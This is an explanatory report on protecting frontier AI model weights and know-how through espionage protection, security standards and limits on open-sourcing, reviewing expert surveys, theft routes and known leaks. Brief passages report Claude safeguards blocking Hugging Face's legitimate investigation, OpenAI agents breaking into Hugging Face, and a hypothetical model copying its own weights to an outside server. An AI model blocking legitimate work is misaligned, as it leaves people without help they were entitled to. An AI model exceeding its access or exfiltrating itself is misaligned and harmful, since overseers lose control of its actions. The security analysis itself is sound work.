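# Espionage protection, security standards and limits on open-sourcing at AI developers

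## What are these three safeguards, and what do they protect?

Many researchers and policy experts recommend that companies developing frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time, adopt espionage protection, information security standards and limits on open-sourcing. Espionage protection aims to stop governments and rival firms from obtaining a company's secrets by hacking, recruiting employees or other means. Information security standards are published sets of controls, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that a company can use to check how it stores data, grants access and responds to break-ins. A limit on open-sourcing is a commitment not to publish a powerful model for anyone to download unless the company can show that publication is safe.

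These practices aim to determine who has a model and who knows how to build another, because a developer can enforce rules about a model's use only while it controls the model. These practices do little to make the model better behaved.

### Model weights

Most of the discussion concerns a model's weights. A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units connected to each other. A weight is a number that gives the strength of one connection. During training, software feeds the network enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights a little each time the output is wrong. Everything the model learns is stored in these billions of numbers.

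The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, puts the cost of developing a leading AI system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. It describes initial training runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), gives older figures for training single models, with a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND's main reason for focusing on protecting the weights is that they are the product of the computing power, data and training methods used to make a model. Anyone who wanted to reproduce the weights without copying them would need to assemble all of these again.

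Running a finished model costs far less than training one. RAND cites an estimate of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, which are fragments of text (four tokens make about three words). At that price, the $78 million reported for GPT-4's training would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The estimate dates from 2024, and newer "reasoning" models use more computing power per question because they work through intermediate steps before they answer, but the gap is so wide that this makes little difference to the comparison.

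Having a model's weights is not enough to run it. The holder also needs the software that runs the model, knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into), and enough chips to handle weights that may take up terabytes, far more than a laptop can manage. RAND does not consider the architecture much of an obstacle, because it is a small piece of information, many employees have to know it, and an attacker might work it out from the structure of the weights. RAND lists only computing power and architecture as prerequisites, which perhaps understates the engineering skill needed to run such a large model. But a government or a well-funded criminal group can hire engineers, so a lack of skill mostly holds back amateurs.

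### Four ways out of a developer's control

The most obvious route is theft of the weights, either by an intruder who breaks into the company's network or by an employee with access who copies the file. The size of a frontier model helps the defender, because terabytes leaving a data centre are easier to notice than a page of notes. It also helps that most people who use a model never need to read its weights directly. Information security standards are the main safeguard against this route, and RAND has defined five levels of protection for weights, based on the attacker each should stop. When the attacker is a state that can bribe or coerce staff, ordinary security begins to overlap with espionage protection.

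Know-how leaks more easily. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. These include new architectures, better ways to clean training data, methods for refining a model after its initial training, and ways to make a finished model cheaper to run. An insight can fill tens of thousands of lines of code or fit into a few sentences. Experts at a workshop the researchers held in 2025 thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which nearly all current language models rely, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

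A stolen insight helps a rival improve the models it trains, but doesn't give it a working model as stolen weights do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make the model more helpful. A rival who had learned the method before its inventors published it could have improved every language model it trained from then on. Training models takes chips, data and engineers, so an insight is most useful to a well-equipped competitor, while weights are useful to anyone who can run them. Weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them.

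Language models from 2012 to 2023 illustrate how much methods matter, because the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. This figure covers the whole field, including published ideas, so it does not measure what one company's secrets would be worth to a thief, but it does explain why a company would want to keep them. Espionage protection safeguards these secrets, in particular through compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee only the knowledge their job requires.

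Developers can also copy a model through its answers. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" by using the teacher's outputs, without needing access to its weights. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned, or further trained, highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. They add that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, because it needs an existing teacher, but that it can spread advanced capabilities even from models whose weights stay private.

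Developers routinely distil their own models, and the US agencies that now warn about distillation accept it as a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They object to distilling someone else's restricted model. In a September 2026 advisory, they accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens over millions of interactions with US models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. None of the three practices neatly fits this kind of copying, because the copier can send questions through a service the developer offers to customers, without breaking into a server or recruiting an employee. The closest match is espionage protection, specifically watching for suspicious patterns of use and cutting off the accounts behind them.

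Finally, a developer may knowingly give up control of the weights by publishing them, often for good reasons. Publication lets researchers examine the model, small organisations build on work they could not afford to do themselves, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. Only a limit on open-sourcing addresses this route, since there is no intruder to keep out.

The safeguards depend on one another. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no further value once the model is public. Withholding a model also protects little if a thief can take it.

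### Open-weight, open-source and API access

People often use "open-sourcing" for any release of a model's weights. The more exact term for most such releases is "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download the weights but the developer keeps the training code and data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a considerably stricter definition for AI, under which everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must describe data that it cannot lawfully or practically share, but need not release them. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) list Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral among the well-known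 models that don't meet this definition, and OLMo among the examples of open-source AI.

With access through an application programming interface (API), by contrast, the model stays on servers that the developer controls. The user's software sends a request and receives an answer but never holds the weights. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through an API. The table follows Bengio and colleagues' scale of access, except that its last example comes from the OSPO Alliance.

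| Form of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 |
| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt the model through the developer's service | GPT-5 |
| Open-weight | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
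| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study how the developer made it, within licence limits | BLOOM |
| Fully open | The same, without restrictions on use | OLMo |

For safety, the most important distinction is between API access and open weights. Someone who wants to misuse a model can run and modify it with the weights alone, and gains little from also having the training data. The distinction between open-weight and open-source matters more for the spread of know-how, because a developer that publishes its full training code also reveals algorithmic insights.

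### What a developer can undo

A recent case shows how control over the servers helps a developer respond to misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for advanced biological work that could aid weapons development. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the company banned the accounts, shared its findings with government authorities and other AI developers, and strengthened its safety measures. Because the requests passed through a service it ran, Anthropic could look for misuse, close accounts, and change the safeguards for every user at once. After an earlier cybercrime case, Anthropic (2025) built an automated screening tool tailored to that kind of abuse. If a problem had proved too serious to patch, the company could have withdrawn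 the model.

Account bans are routine. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That count leaves out any misuse the company missed, and a banned user can try again under another name. Still, each new attempt has to get past a developer that can learn from the last one.

Suppose the same researchers had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer would have had no account to ban and probably would not have known that anything had happened. It could have released a safer version, but nobody would have had to install it. The researchers could also have removed the old version's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misusers. But a takedown does not remove copies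 that people have already saved or posted elsewhere, and a motivated person can find one.

The developer's control can also hinder legitimate users. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents in 2026, the safeguards on advanced Claude models misclassified its attempts to reverse-engineer the attack as attempts to carry one out, and blocked them. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to help with the work, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* recounts. It benefited from the same independence from the developer that helps people misuse these models.

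Stolen weights are just as hard to recall as published ones, but fewer people have them at first. A government that stole a model might guard it closely, and the developer might never find out. A thief could also post the model online, which would have the same result as an open release but without any testing beforehand. Leaks provide a partial precedent. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true if a leak by someone with permission to hold a copy does not count as theft.

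Losses by the other routes are also hard to reverse, though they may matter less over time. A competitor cannot unlearn a training method, but some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks before others find them independently or something better replaces them. A developer that detects distillation can stop further copying by closing the accounts, but the student model keeps what it has already learned.

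### What "best practice" means here

The term "best practice" is more aspirational in AI security than in many trades, where it describes what competent firms already do. In its 2024 study of model weights, RAND urged companies to keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and set up programmes against insider threats, meaning theft or leaks by people with legitimate access. RAND said in its announcement that none of its priority measures was in wide use, although companies could put all of them in place within a year. It offered its benchmarks as guidelines and explicitly not as requirements. Likewise, a 2023 survey asked experts for their opinions on whether AI companies should adopt the three practices.

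A norm of this kind can become binding in stages. Companies first adopt it voluntarily, often in a frontier safety framework, which is a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. A standards body may then turn the norm into a list of controls that an auditor can check, and a legislature may make some version of the list compulsory. The order varies, and the process can stop at any stage. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues described most efforts to manage AI risks as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to write some of them into law.

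A safeguard needs more exact wording before anyone can check or enforce it. "Do not publish a powerful model unless it is safe" is clear enough for an expert to endorse, but an auditor or a court would need to know which models count as powerful, how much risk is acceptable, and who has to be convinced.

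## How strongly do experts support these practices?

The most direct evidence comes from *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023), a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The researchers invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The questions were about "AGI labs", companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among these companies.

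Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what such companies should do, 30 of them compulsory. The scale ran from -2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), and respondents could also choose "I don't know". The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or between 13 and 22 seconds per statement.

Most respondents supported nearly all of the 50 statements. The mean score across the statements was 1.39, and on average 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement while 4.6% disagreed. Because agreement of 80% or 90% is ordinary in this survey, the differences between statements are more informative than the raw percentages.

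| Statement | Answers | Agree | Disagree | Don't know | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against espionage (optional) | 38 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0% | 1.63 |
| Security standards | 51 | 78.4% | 5.9% | 13.7% | 1.48 |
| Military-grade information security | 51 | 88.2% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 1.40 |
| No unsafe open-sourcing | 51 | 84.3% | 13.7% | 0% | 1.25 |

### Espionage and security standards

Of the 38 people who answered whether labs should "take adequate measures to tackle the risk of state-sponsored or industrial espionage", 37 agreed, 27 of them strongly. Thirteen people skipped the question, but even if all of them had disagreed, 37 of 51 respondents (73%) would still have been in favour.

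The statement on security standards was that labs should comply with standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 (an international standard for managing information security) or the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, and that these need tailoring to an AGI context. Agreement was 78.4%, which looks rather weak for this survey, but the total includes seven people who answered "I don't know". Of the 44 who gave an opinion, 40 (91%) agreed. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their examples were too specific and that some respondents didn't know the standards. The statement also makes two claims, so it is unclear how someone who wants labs to follow ISO/IEC 27001 unchanged should answer.

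Respondents were about as willing to endorse a far more demanding practice, "military-grade information security". Under this practice, a lab's security should grow in proportion to the capabilities of its models, "eventually matching or exceeding that of intelligence agencies". Of the 50 people with an opinion, 45 (90%) agreed. The word "eventually" probably made agreement more likely, since people could agree without saying that any company needed such security in 2023.

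Employees of AI labs, who would have to comply with security standards, gave them a mean rating of 1.27, against 1.89 for academics and 1.70 for people at think tanks and nonprofits. Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between sectors on any statement, and the gap here is due to the three respondents who strongly disagreed. The published means and standard errors are only consistent with all three working at labs. The other 19 lab employees average 1.79, the same as the 19 academics and civil-society respondents who gave a rating.

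A similar problem affects the paper's claim that lab employees were more supportive than academics across the whole list, with means of 1.54 and 1.16 respectively. The item-by-item means in its appendix average 1.42 for lab employees and 1.45 for academics. It seems safest not to rely on the sector comparisons in either direction.

### Open-sourcing

Respondents were more divided on the third practice, that labs should not open-source a powerful model unless they can show that doing so is "sufficiently safe". Forty-three of 51 agreed, 29 of them strongly, but seven disagreed. Only two statements drew a larger share of disagreement: that labs should avoid deploying models far more capable than any existing ones (16.2%), and that they should let researchers from other labs scrutinise their models before deployment (15.4%).

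The respondents also seem to have made up their minds. Nobody chose "I don't know" and only one person chose the neutral option, whereas eight people gave one of those two answers about the security standards. The means were similar for labs (1.24), academia (1.36) and civil society (1.27), so opinion doesn't seem to divide between companies and everyone else.

The seven respondents' reasons for objecting are unknown. They might have thought that openness makes AI safer, that the developer shouldn't carry the burden of proof, or that nobody could ever demonstrate safety to the required standard. The statement's title in the list of survey statements, "No open-sourcing", may also have put off some respondents who read it quickly and took it for a ban. Schuett and colleagues changed it to "no unsafe open-sourcing" in the paper to avoid misconceptions.

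A related statement, that labs should strongly consider releasing powerful models only through an API, had even less support despite its softer wording, with 76.5% agreeing and a mean of 1.19. Schuett and colleagues suspect that both statements were too general, because the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances. If they are right, the lower scores reflect doubt about a blanket rule more than opposition to withholding weights in particular cases.

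### How much weight the agreement can bear

Schuett and colleagues chose the experts to invite by hand, picking sectors, then organisations within them, then individuals. They judged expertise by criteria such as publications and job roles. They acknowledge that this probably favoured people they already knew, and that those who answered may differ from those who didn't. They argue that the 92 invited experts include a large share of the leading people in a small field. The sample is reasonable for learning what specialists in AGI safety and governance think, but it leaves out most security engineers, most people who build on open models, and experts from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

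About half the respondents worked at AI labs. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation and one listed Hugging Face, which hosts open models. None listed Meta, which develops the Llama models, though some of the 18 unnamed respondents could have worked there.

The make-up of the sample matters more for open-sourcing than for espionage. Lab employees are well placed to know how exposed their employers are to spies, and stricter security would inconvenience them more than most, so their support is informative even though their employers may also have commercial reasons to guard secrets. Withholding weights mostly disadvantages outsiders, such as academics and small companies that want to study or adapt a model. A survey that included more of these people might well have found a larger share of objectors than seven in 51.

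Two evaluators commissioned by The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research, raised the same worry, though both rated the paper highly. One asked whether the sample over-represented people who already shared the priorities of AGI safety. The other pointed out that the choice of statements might be circular. Schuett and colleagues took some statements from what labs were already doing or planning to do, so it is unsurprising that people at labs approved.

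The wording is probably a bigger problem than the sample. Almost nobody would argue for inadequate protection against spies, so the espionage statement is almost impossible to reject. The phrase "sufficiently safe" in the open-sourcing statement is just as vague. People who think every open-weight model so far has been harmless can agree with the statement, and so can people who would have blocked most of them. Schuett and colleagues accept that the abstract framing likely raised agreement, but call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug" because they aimed to find broadly supported practices that others could then make concrete.

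Respondents also had to guess when the practices should apply. Some may have read the statements as advice for the year of the survey, and others as advice for when AGI is close. It is therefore unclear whether a company that postpones strong security is going against the experts' advice.

Finally, the questions didn't present any trade-offs. The first Unjournal evaluator asked whether people would still support outside audits, or red teaming (paying people to look for a model's flaws by attacking it), if these significantly delayed product releases. Similarly, respondents could endorse "adequate measures" against espionage without considering that these may require a company to keep its own researchers from discussing their work with each other. Because Schuett and colleagues didn't ask for reasons either, their results don't show which respondents had considered such drawbacks and accepted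 them. The second evaluator noted that agreement could mean "a host of different things".

Despite these limitations, the survey is good evidence that few specialists opposed espionage protection or security standards in principle, and that most thought a developer should have to justify publishing a powerful model. It gives little support for any particular level of security or any particular release decision.

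### What later surveys asked

Of the later studies that asked experts related questions, the closest match is *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), which invited 303 experts and received 76 complete responses. It asked whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Respondents had to assume that the law required the measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it.

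One of the 27 measures, "advanced information security", combined cybersecurity with safeguards against insider threats to protect proprietary and unreleased weights. It received mixed responses and isn't among the eight that Uuk and colleagues recommend as priorities. The top-rated measures were incident reporting, audits by outsiders before deployment, and risk assessments.

This result is compatible with the near-unanimity of 2023, although it looks weaker. Respondents had to rate how well the measure addresses bias as well as weapons, and keeping weights from thieves does little about a hiring tool that discriminates against women. In written comments, many called information security generally helpful as a best practice. One called it a "no-brainer", and another called it a "bare minimum" that nobody would object to but that wouldn't advance safety very far. A person with either view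 could have strongly agreed with the GovAI statements. Uuk and colleagues warn that a high effectiveness rating is not an endorsement, because they didn't ask about costs.

The comments also include some of the reasoning missing from the GovAI data. Several experts thought the benefit depended on how much more dangerous private models were than those already publicly available. One said there was no precedent for stealing a private model. Others doubted that the measure would achieve much while open-source models exist, and one strongly opposed forcing those models to close.

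Uuk and colleagues did not ask survey respondents to rate a limit on open-sourcing as a separate measure. An earlier list of 37 measures, which 15 people rated before a workshop, included a staged release before a developer publishes weights. In the final survey, this became one sentence in the description of a broader measure, deploying powerful models in stages, so readers cannot separate support for it from support for the rest of the measure. When Uuk and colleagues invited further suggestions, some experts proposed limits, including a ban on open access to models above a certain risk or capability threshold and a ban on the irreversible release of weights before evaluation. These suggestions do not establish how many experts supported such limits.

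Only 7.9% of respondents in this sample were from industry, a different balance from the first survey. The two samples also overlapped, as at least three people appear in both surveys' published participant lists.

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a survey about research funding, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues). It asked 53 experts to rate areas from a list of 105 technical research topics. For each topic, they judged whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether about $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Eight topics scored high on importance but low on expected progress for that money. Several of these were in security engineering, including access control, supply chain integrity, and management of the keys that protect model weights.

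The respondents rated research, not company policy, and they only rated topics they knew, so even some of the top-ranked topics had just three or four ratings. Still, the result shows, as the 2023 survey could not, that experts who consider security important also expect parts of it to be expensive and slow. RAND's view that companies could adopt its priority measures within a year is consistent with this, because those measures rely largely on existing methods, while O'Brien and colleagues asked about problems that still need research.

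The largest of these surveys is the least directly related to the three practices. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons, read each other's responses, and can then revise their own. The experts rated 24 risks and judged who should deal with them. They estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments added no new safeguards. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. So the experts wanted developers to act, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask whether that should mean guarding model weights, withholding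 them or something else. The Delphi method would suit that question well because it records why experts disagree and whether they change their minds after reading opposing views.

It would also help to survey more people in China, which is home to several of the leading open-weight developers. None of the 33 named GovAI respondents gave a Chinese affiliation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking American and Chinese experts what the risks of AI are and how best to address each one, and predicts that their answers would currently be contradictory, with no clear majority. This is a guess, but if it is right, the 2023 consensus belongs to a fairly small professional community, and open-sourcing is a likely point of disagreement in a broader survey.

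## Why would preventing theft reduce the risk from AI?

The surveys recorded few of the experts' reasons, so this section relies on written arguments for preventing theft, starting with what a thief would gain.

### A cheap model without safeguards

Most people who might misuse a frontier model can't build their own because training one costs too much. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) puts the cost of a training run at close to $1 billion and notes that the US tries to keep the necessary chips from its adversaries through export controls. A government that steals a finished model avoids most of the expense and most of the need for those chips.

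Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and, as with an open-weight model, fine-tune away its safeguards. RAND calls this a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the weights.

A thief also lacks some of the developer's reasons for caution. A company whose model helped someone build a weapon could face lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. A criminal gang or foreign intelligence agency that stole the model would have much less to fear from these consequences, although some governments would still worry about retaliation or an accident at home.

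The harm from a theft depends on what the stolen model can do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a US think tank, expects that if Chinese models matched the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, groups that have already penetrated US infrastructure and telecommunications companies would carry out faster and less detectable intrusions. CNAS was writing about distillation, but stolen weights would supply the same skills more completely. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of companies' internal models, adds that theft by malicious actors could lead to new pandemics. Both are forecasts rather than accounts of past attacks.

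### Pressure to hurry

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an imagined case in which a US company has a model that makes its AI research about ten times faster. The company doubts its safeguards and plans to stop development for at least a few months. A foreign state then steals the model's weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build more powerful ones. The state may lose control of these new models if it lacks proper safeguards, and even with safeguards it could use them to attack other countries.

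Wasil and colleagues claim only that this scenario is plausible, but a careful company does gain little safety by pausing if someone less careful has the same model. Fear of such a rival can also prevent a pause. In another of their scenarios, a safety team asks to slow down and the company's leaders refuse, because they expect a less cautious competitor to build something equally powerful. Theft would give those leaders a better reason to refuse. The size of this effect is hard to judge, because companies already hurry to beat competitors who haven't stolen anything, and a company with a secure lead might not use it to improve safety.

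Stealing methods can also shorten a leader's lead. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a developer two years behind on methods needs about eight times as much as the leader. Stealing all of the leader's methods would close that gap, though a thief would gain less in practice because developers publish some of their improvements anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it "highly contested" whether society is better off when general improvements spread or when developers control them. The case for guarding a dangerous model's weights is therefore stronger than the case for guarding every training technique.

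### Safeguards that depend on control

Most plans for handling a dangerous model assume that someone responsible still controls it. Wasil and colleagues recommend that a government facing runaway AI progress halt development and secure the weights within 48 hours. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers get a regulator's approval before deploying a frontier model, as aircraft makers do for a new type of plane. The regulator would also verify security measures before training begins, because a thief could take the model before it reaches the approval stage.

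Deleting a dangerous model would not be enough to end the risk from it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, points out that developers keep many copies of the weights on different machines during training and save many intermediate versions. Even if a company deleted every copy, other governments might not be able to confirm it. The paper therefore recommends monitoring what the developer runs and continuing to check that nobody moves the weights elsewhere. Those checks would have to cover the developer too, since defences against foreign hackers don't stop it from extracting weights from secure hardware, which it could do much more easily than an outsider could.

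Some safeguards work no matter who has the model. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile vaccines. Bengio and colleagues list both among measures that could make society more resilient to biological attacks, but found little evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI risks in particular.

### Models used only inside a company

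The most valuable model to steal may be one that the public has never used. Delaney and Acharya note that companies keep the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude internal for months before releasing them. In August 2025, OpenAI had an internal model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's leading mathematics competition, and it did not plan to release the model for months. A company whose model can do AI research has a further reason to keep it internal, because its competitors would be among the customers. A state that wanted to overtake the leading developers would need to steal such a model before release. If the model could do research, it could then help the state build the next one.

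Internal models can also have fewer safeguards. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds:

- "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual refusals and which staff use in safety tests
- models that researchers have deliberately trained to cheat or deceive, in order to study the behaviour
- models with extra training in fields such as biology, which help a company estimate how dangerous a release could become

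Safety research produces some of the models that most need protection, including helpful-only models, which a thief could use without having to remove any refusals.

The essay recommends that companies list all their internal models, work out which ones pose more risk than their best public model, and give those stronger protection. Many internal models would not need it. For example, a small model that cheats in a laboratory experiment would be of little use to a spy. Starting with the riskiest models would also let a company test strict security on a few systems before extending it to the rest. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had done this well, because they often don't know which internal models exist.

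The same security can also help against a model that acts without authorisation. Such a model might try to copy its own weights to an outside server, and limits on access and outgoing data would obstruct it much as they would a human thief. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so developers can no longer treat unauthorised action by a model as purely hypothetical. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts to rank tasks in AI security. Studying how AI systems might attack the infrastructure they run on ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness.

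### A rough calculation

A simple formula combines the main parts of the argument:

**Risk removed = fall in the chance of theft × chance the thief can use the model harmfully × share of that harm not available by other means × size of the harm**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that better security cuts the chance of theft from 25% to 10%, that a thief has a 50% chance of being able to use the model harmfully, and that 30% of the resulting harm could not have happened another way, such as through a different model. The better security then prevents an average of (0.25 − 0.10) × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.25% of the harm, or 2,250 deaths if the harm were 100,000 deaths.

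The other rows in this table are also invented, and show how much the answer depends on the situation.

| Case | Fall in chance of theft | Chance of harmful use | Share not available otherwise | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.25% |
| A similar model is already public | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.15% |
| An internal model is far ahead of public ones | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6% |
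| Security stops criminals, but the likely thief is a state | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.54% |

Because the factors multiply, security achieves almost nothing if any of them is close to zero. RAND likewise tells companies to consider whether comparable capabilities are already available before deciding how well to protect a model. The formula leaves out the effect of theft on how fast other developers move and the harm that security measures might do, both of which could matter a great deal.

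### Whether rivals would catch up anyway

Preventing theft may seem pointless if a rival will soon build an equally capable model. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that controls weaken after one developer demonstrates a capability, because better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge make it cheaper to reproduce. More actors then find it worth the price, and enforcement can eventually demand more than governments can sustain. The paper concludes that tools such as export controls delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently.

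Protection against theft also gives people more time to prepare, because a rival that can steal a model gets it sooner and pays for a break-in instead of a training run. A year's delay is worth little if nobody uses it to prepare. Sytsma recommends controlling the inputs that turn a capability into a harm, since these may stay scarce after the models have spread. Delaney and Acharya suggest giving cybersecurity firms early access to new models so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. However, Bengio and colleagues describe known spending on resilience as small compared with investment in AI.

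Rivals might also fail to catch up. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) contrasts the view that competitors erode an early lead in AGI with the view that a leader could make its lead permanent. Preventing theft would matter more in the second case, but it would also help one company or country keep enormous power.

### Commercial secrecy and the concentration of power

Companies have a commercial interest in presenting their secrets as a matter of public safety. RAND acknowledges that the commercial motive for securing models came before the national security one. Of the 32 experts its researchers interviewed about protecting weights, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and four more used to. Three contributors to *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit if developers followed the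 paper's recommendations. RAND had reviewers without a financial stake check the paper for bias.

These interests are a reason to examine the argument carefully, but they don't refute it. Delaney and Acharya expect companies to spend too little on security if left to the market. Defences against the most capable states would be too expensive for any single company, could slow its work, and would partly benefit its competitors. A purely self-interested company would probably settle for much weaker defences.

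The more serious worry is that secrecy hides problems from the public. Wasil and colleagues quote former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind who objected that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies responsible. Such agreements go far beyond what is needed to protect model weights from theft. A company can publish test results, report accidents and let staff speak to regulators without giving anyone a copy of the model.

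Some inspections require sensitive details. Gekker and colleagues argue that proprietary concerns should not limit assessments, especially of high-risk systems. They suggest using inspectors with security clearances and disclosing different amounts of information to different people. Delaney and Acharya want the US government to require companies to tell it about their most capable internal models and their security plans. These arrangements would answer the objection for governments and approved auditors, but independent academics and the public would still have to rely on what they chose to disclose.

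Outside inspection also does little to reduce the concentration of power. CNAS (2026) warns that a government could lose some of its power to protect national security if one AI provider became too big to fail. It adds that a more decentralised market would make it harder to control access to powerful AI. Theft is a poor remedy for concentration because it gives the model to whoever is best at espionage. Competition law, public oversight and wider access through APIs could spread the benefits without distributing the weights. But if governments don't use such tools, better security strengthens the companies that already lead.

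### The cost to safety research

Strict security slows down everyone at a company, including the people trying to make its models safer. For the highest levels of protection for algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They expect these measures to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights would, because methods are scattered across conversations and documents. A safety researcher who can't discuss a worrying result with a colleague may take longer to understand it, or miss a flaw.

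In the hypothetical starting case, security measures remove 2.25% of the harm. If they also delayed safety research enough to raise the chance of an equally harmful accident by more than 2.25 percentage points, they would do more harm than good.

This objection applies much less to basic security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the burden of the lowest two levels minimal, and limits on reading the weights directly would not affect most staff. Researchers who study a model's internal workings are an exception, and a company may need to build secure tools for them before it tightens access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also recommends asking staff how stricter rules would affect their work.

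### A national lead is not the same as safety

Many American writers on the subject treat US companies' lead as making the world safer. Delaney and Acharya, for instance, warn that theft of a model able to automate research could "flip the global balance of technological power" in China's favour. A reader in China, or in a country that distrusts both governments, has little reason to accept this as a safety argument. The argument is incomplete even for Americans. In a scenario that Wasil and colleagues imagine, the leading company loses control of its AI partly because the company wants to stay ahead, even though its competitors have stolen nothing.

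Some analysts also doubt that a short lead matters so much. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition between the US and China as a marathon to spread AI through the economy rather than a sprint towards AGI.

The safety argument for preventing theft doesn't depend on which country wins. If fewer parties hold a dangerous model, an accident or attack can start in fewer places, and fewer parties would have to agree to stop using it. Wasil and colleagues consider an agreement in which the US and China would limit certain kinds of AI if each could verify the other's compliance. Such an agreement would require good security in both countries, because otherwise a thief could take a model that both governments had promised not to use.

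## Who has tried to take AI secrets, and what did they get?

Court records, company statements and press reports show that since 2022 people have taken or gained access to confidential material at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, not counting any copying by distillation. Most of this material was technical know-how, internal messages and business information. Weights have leaked too, but the known cases date from 2023 and early 2024.

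| Material | Developer and year | What got out | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Meta, 2023 | The first LLaMA models | Someone posted them online |
| Weights | Mistral, 2024 | One model | Someone posted it online |
| Methods | Google, 2022–23 | Files on AI chips and data centres | Google noticed an employee's uploads |
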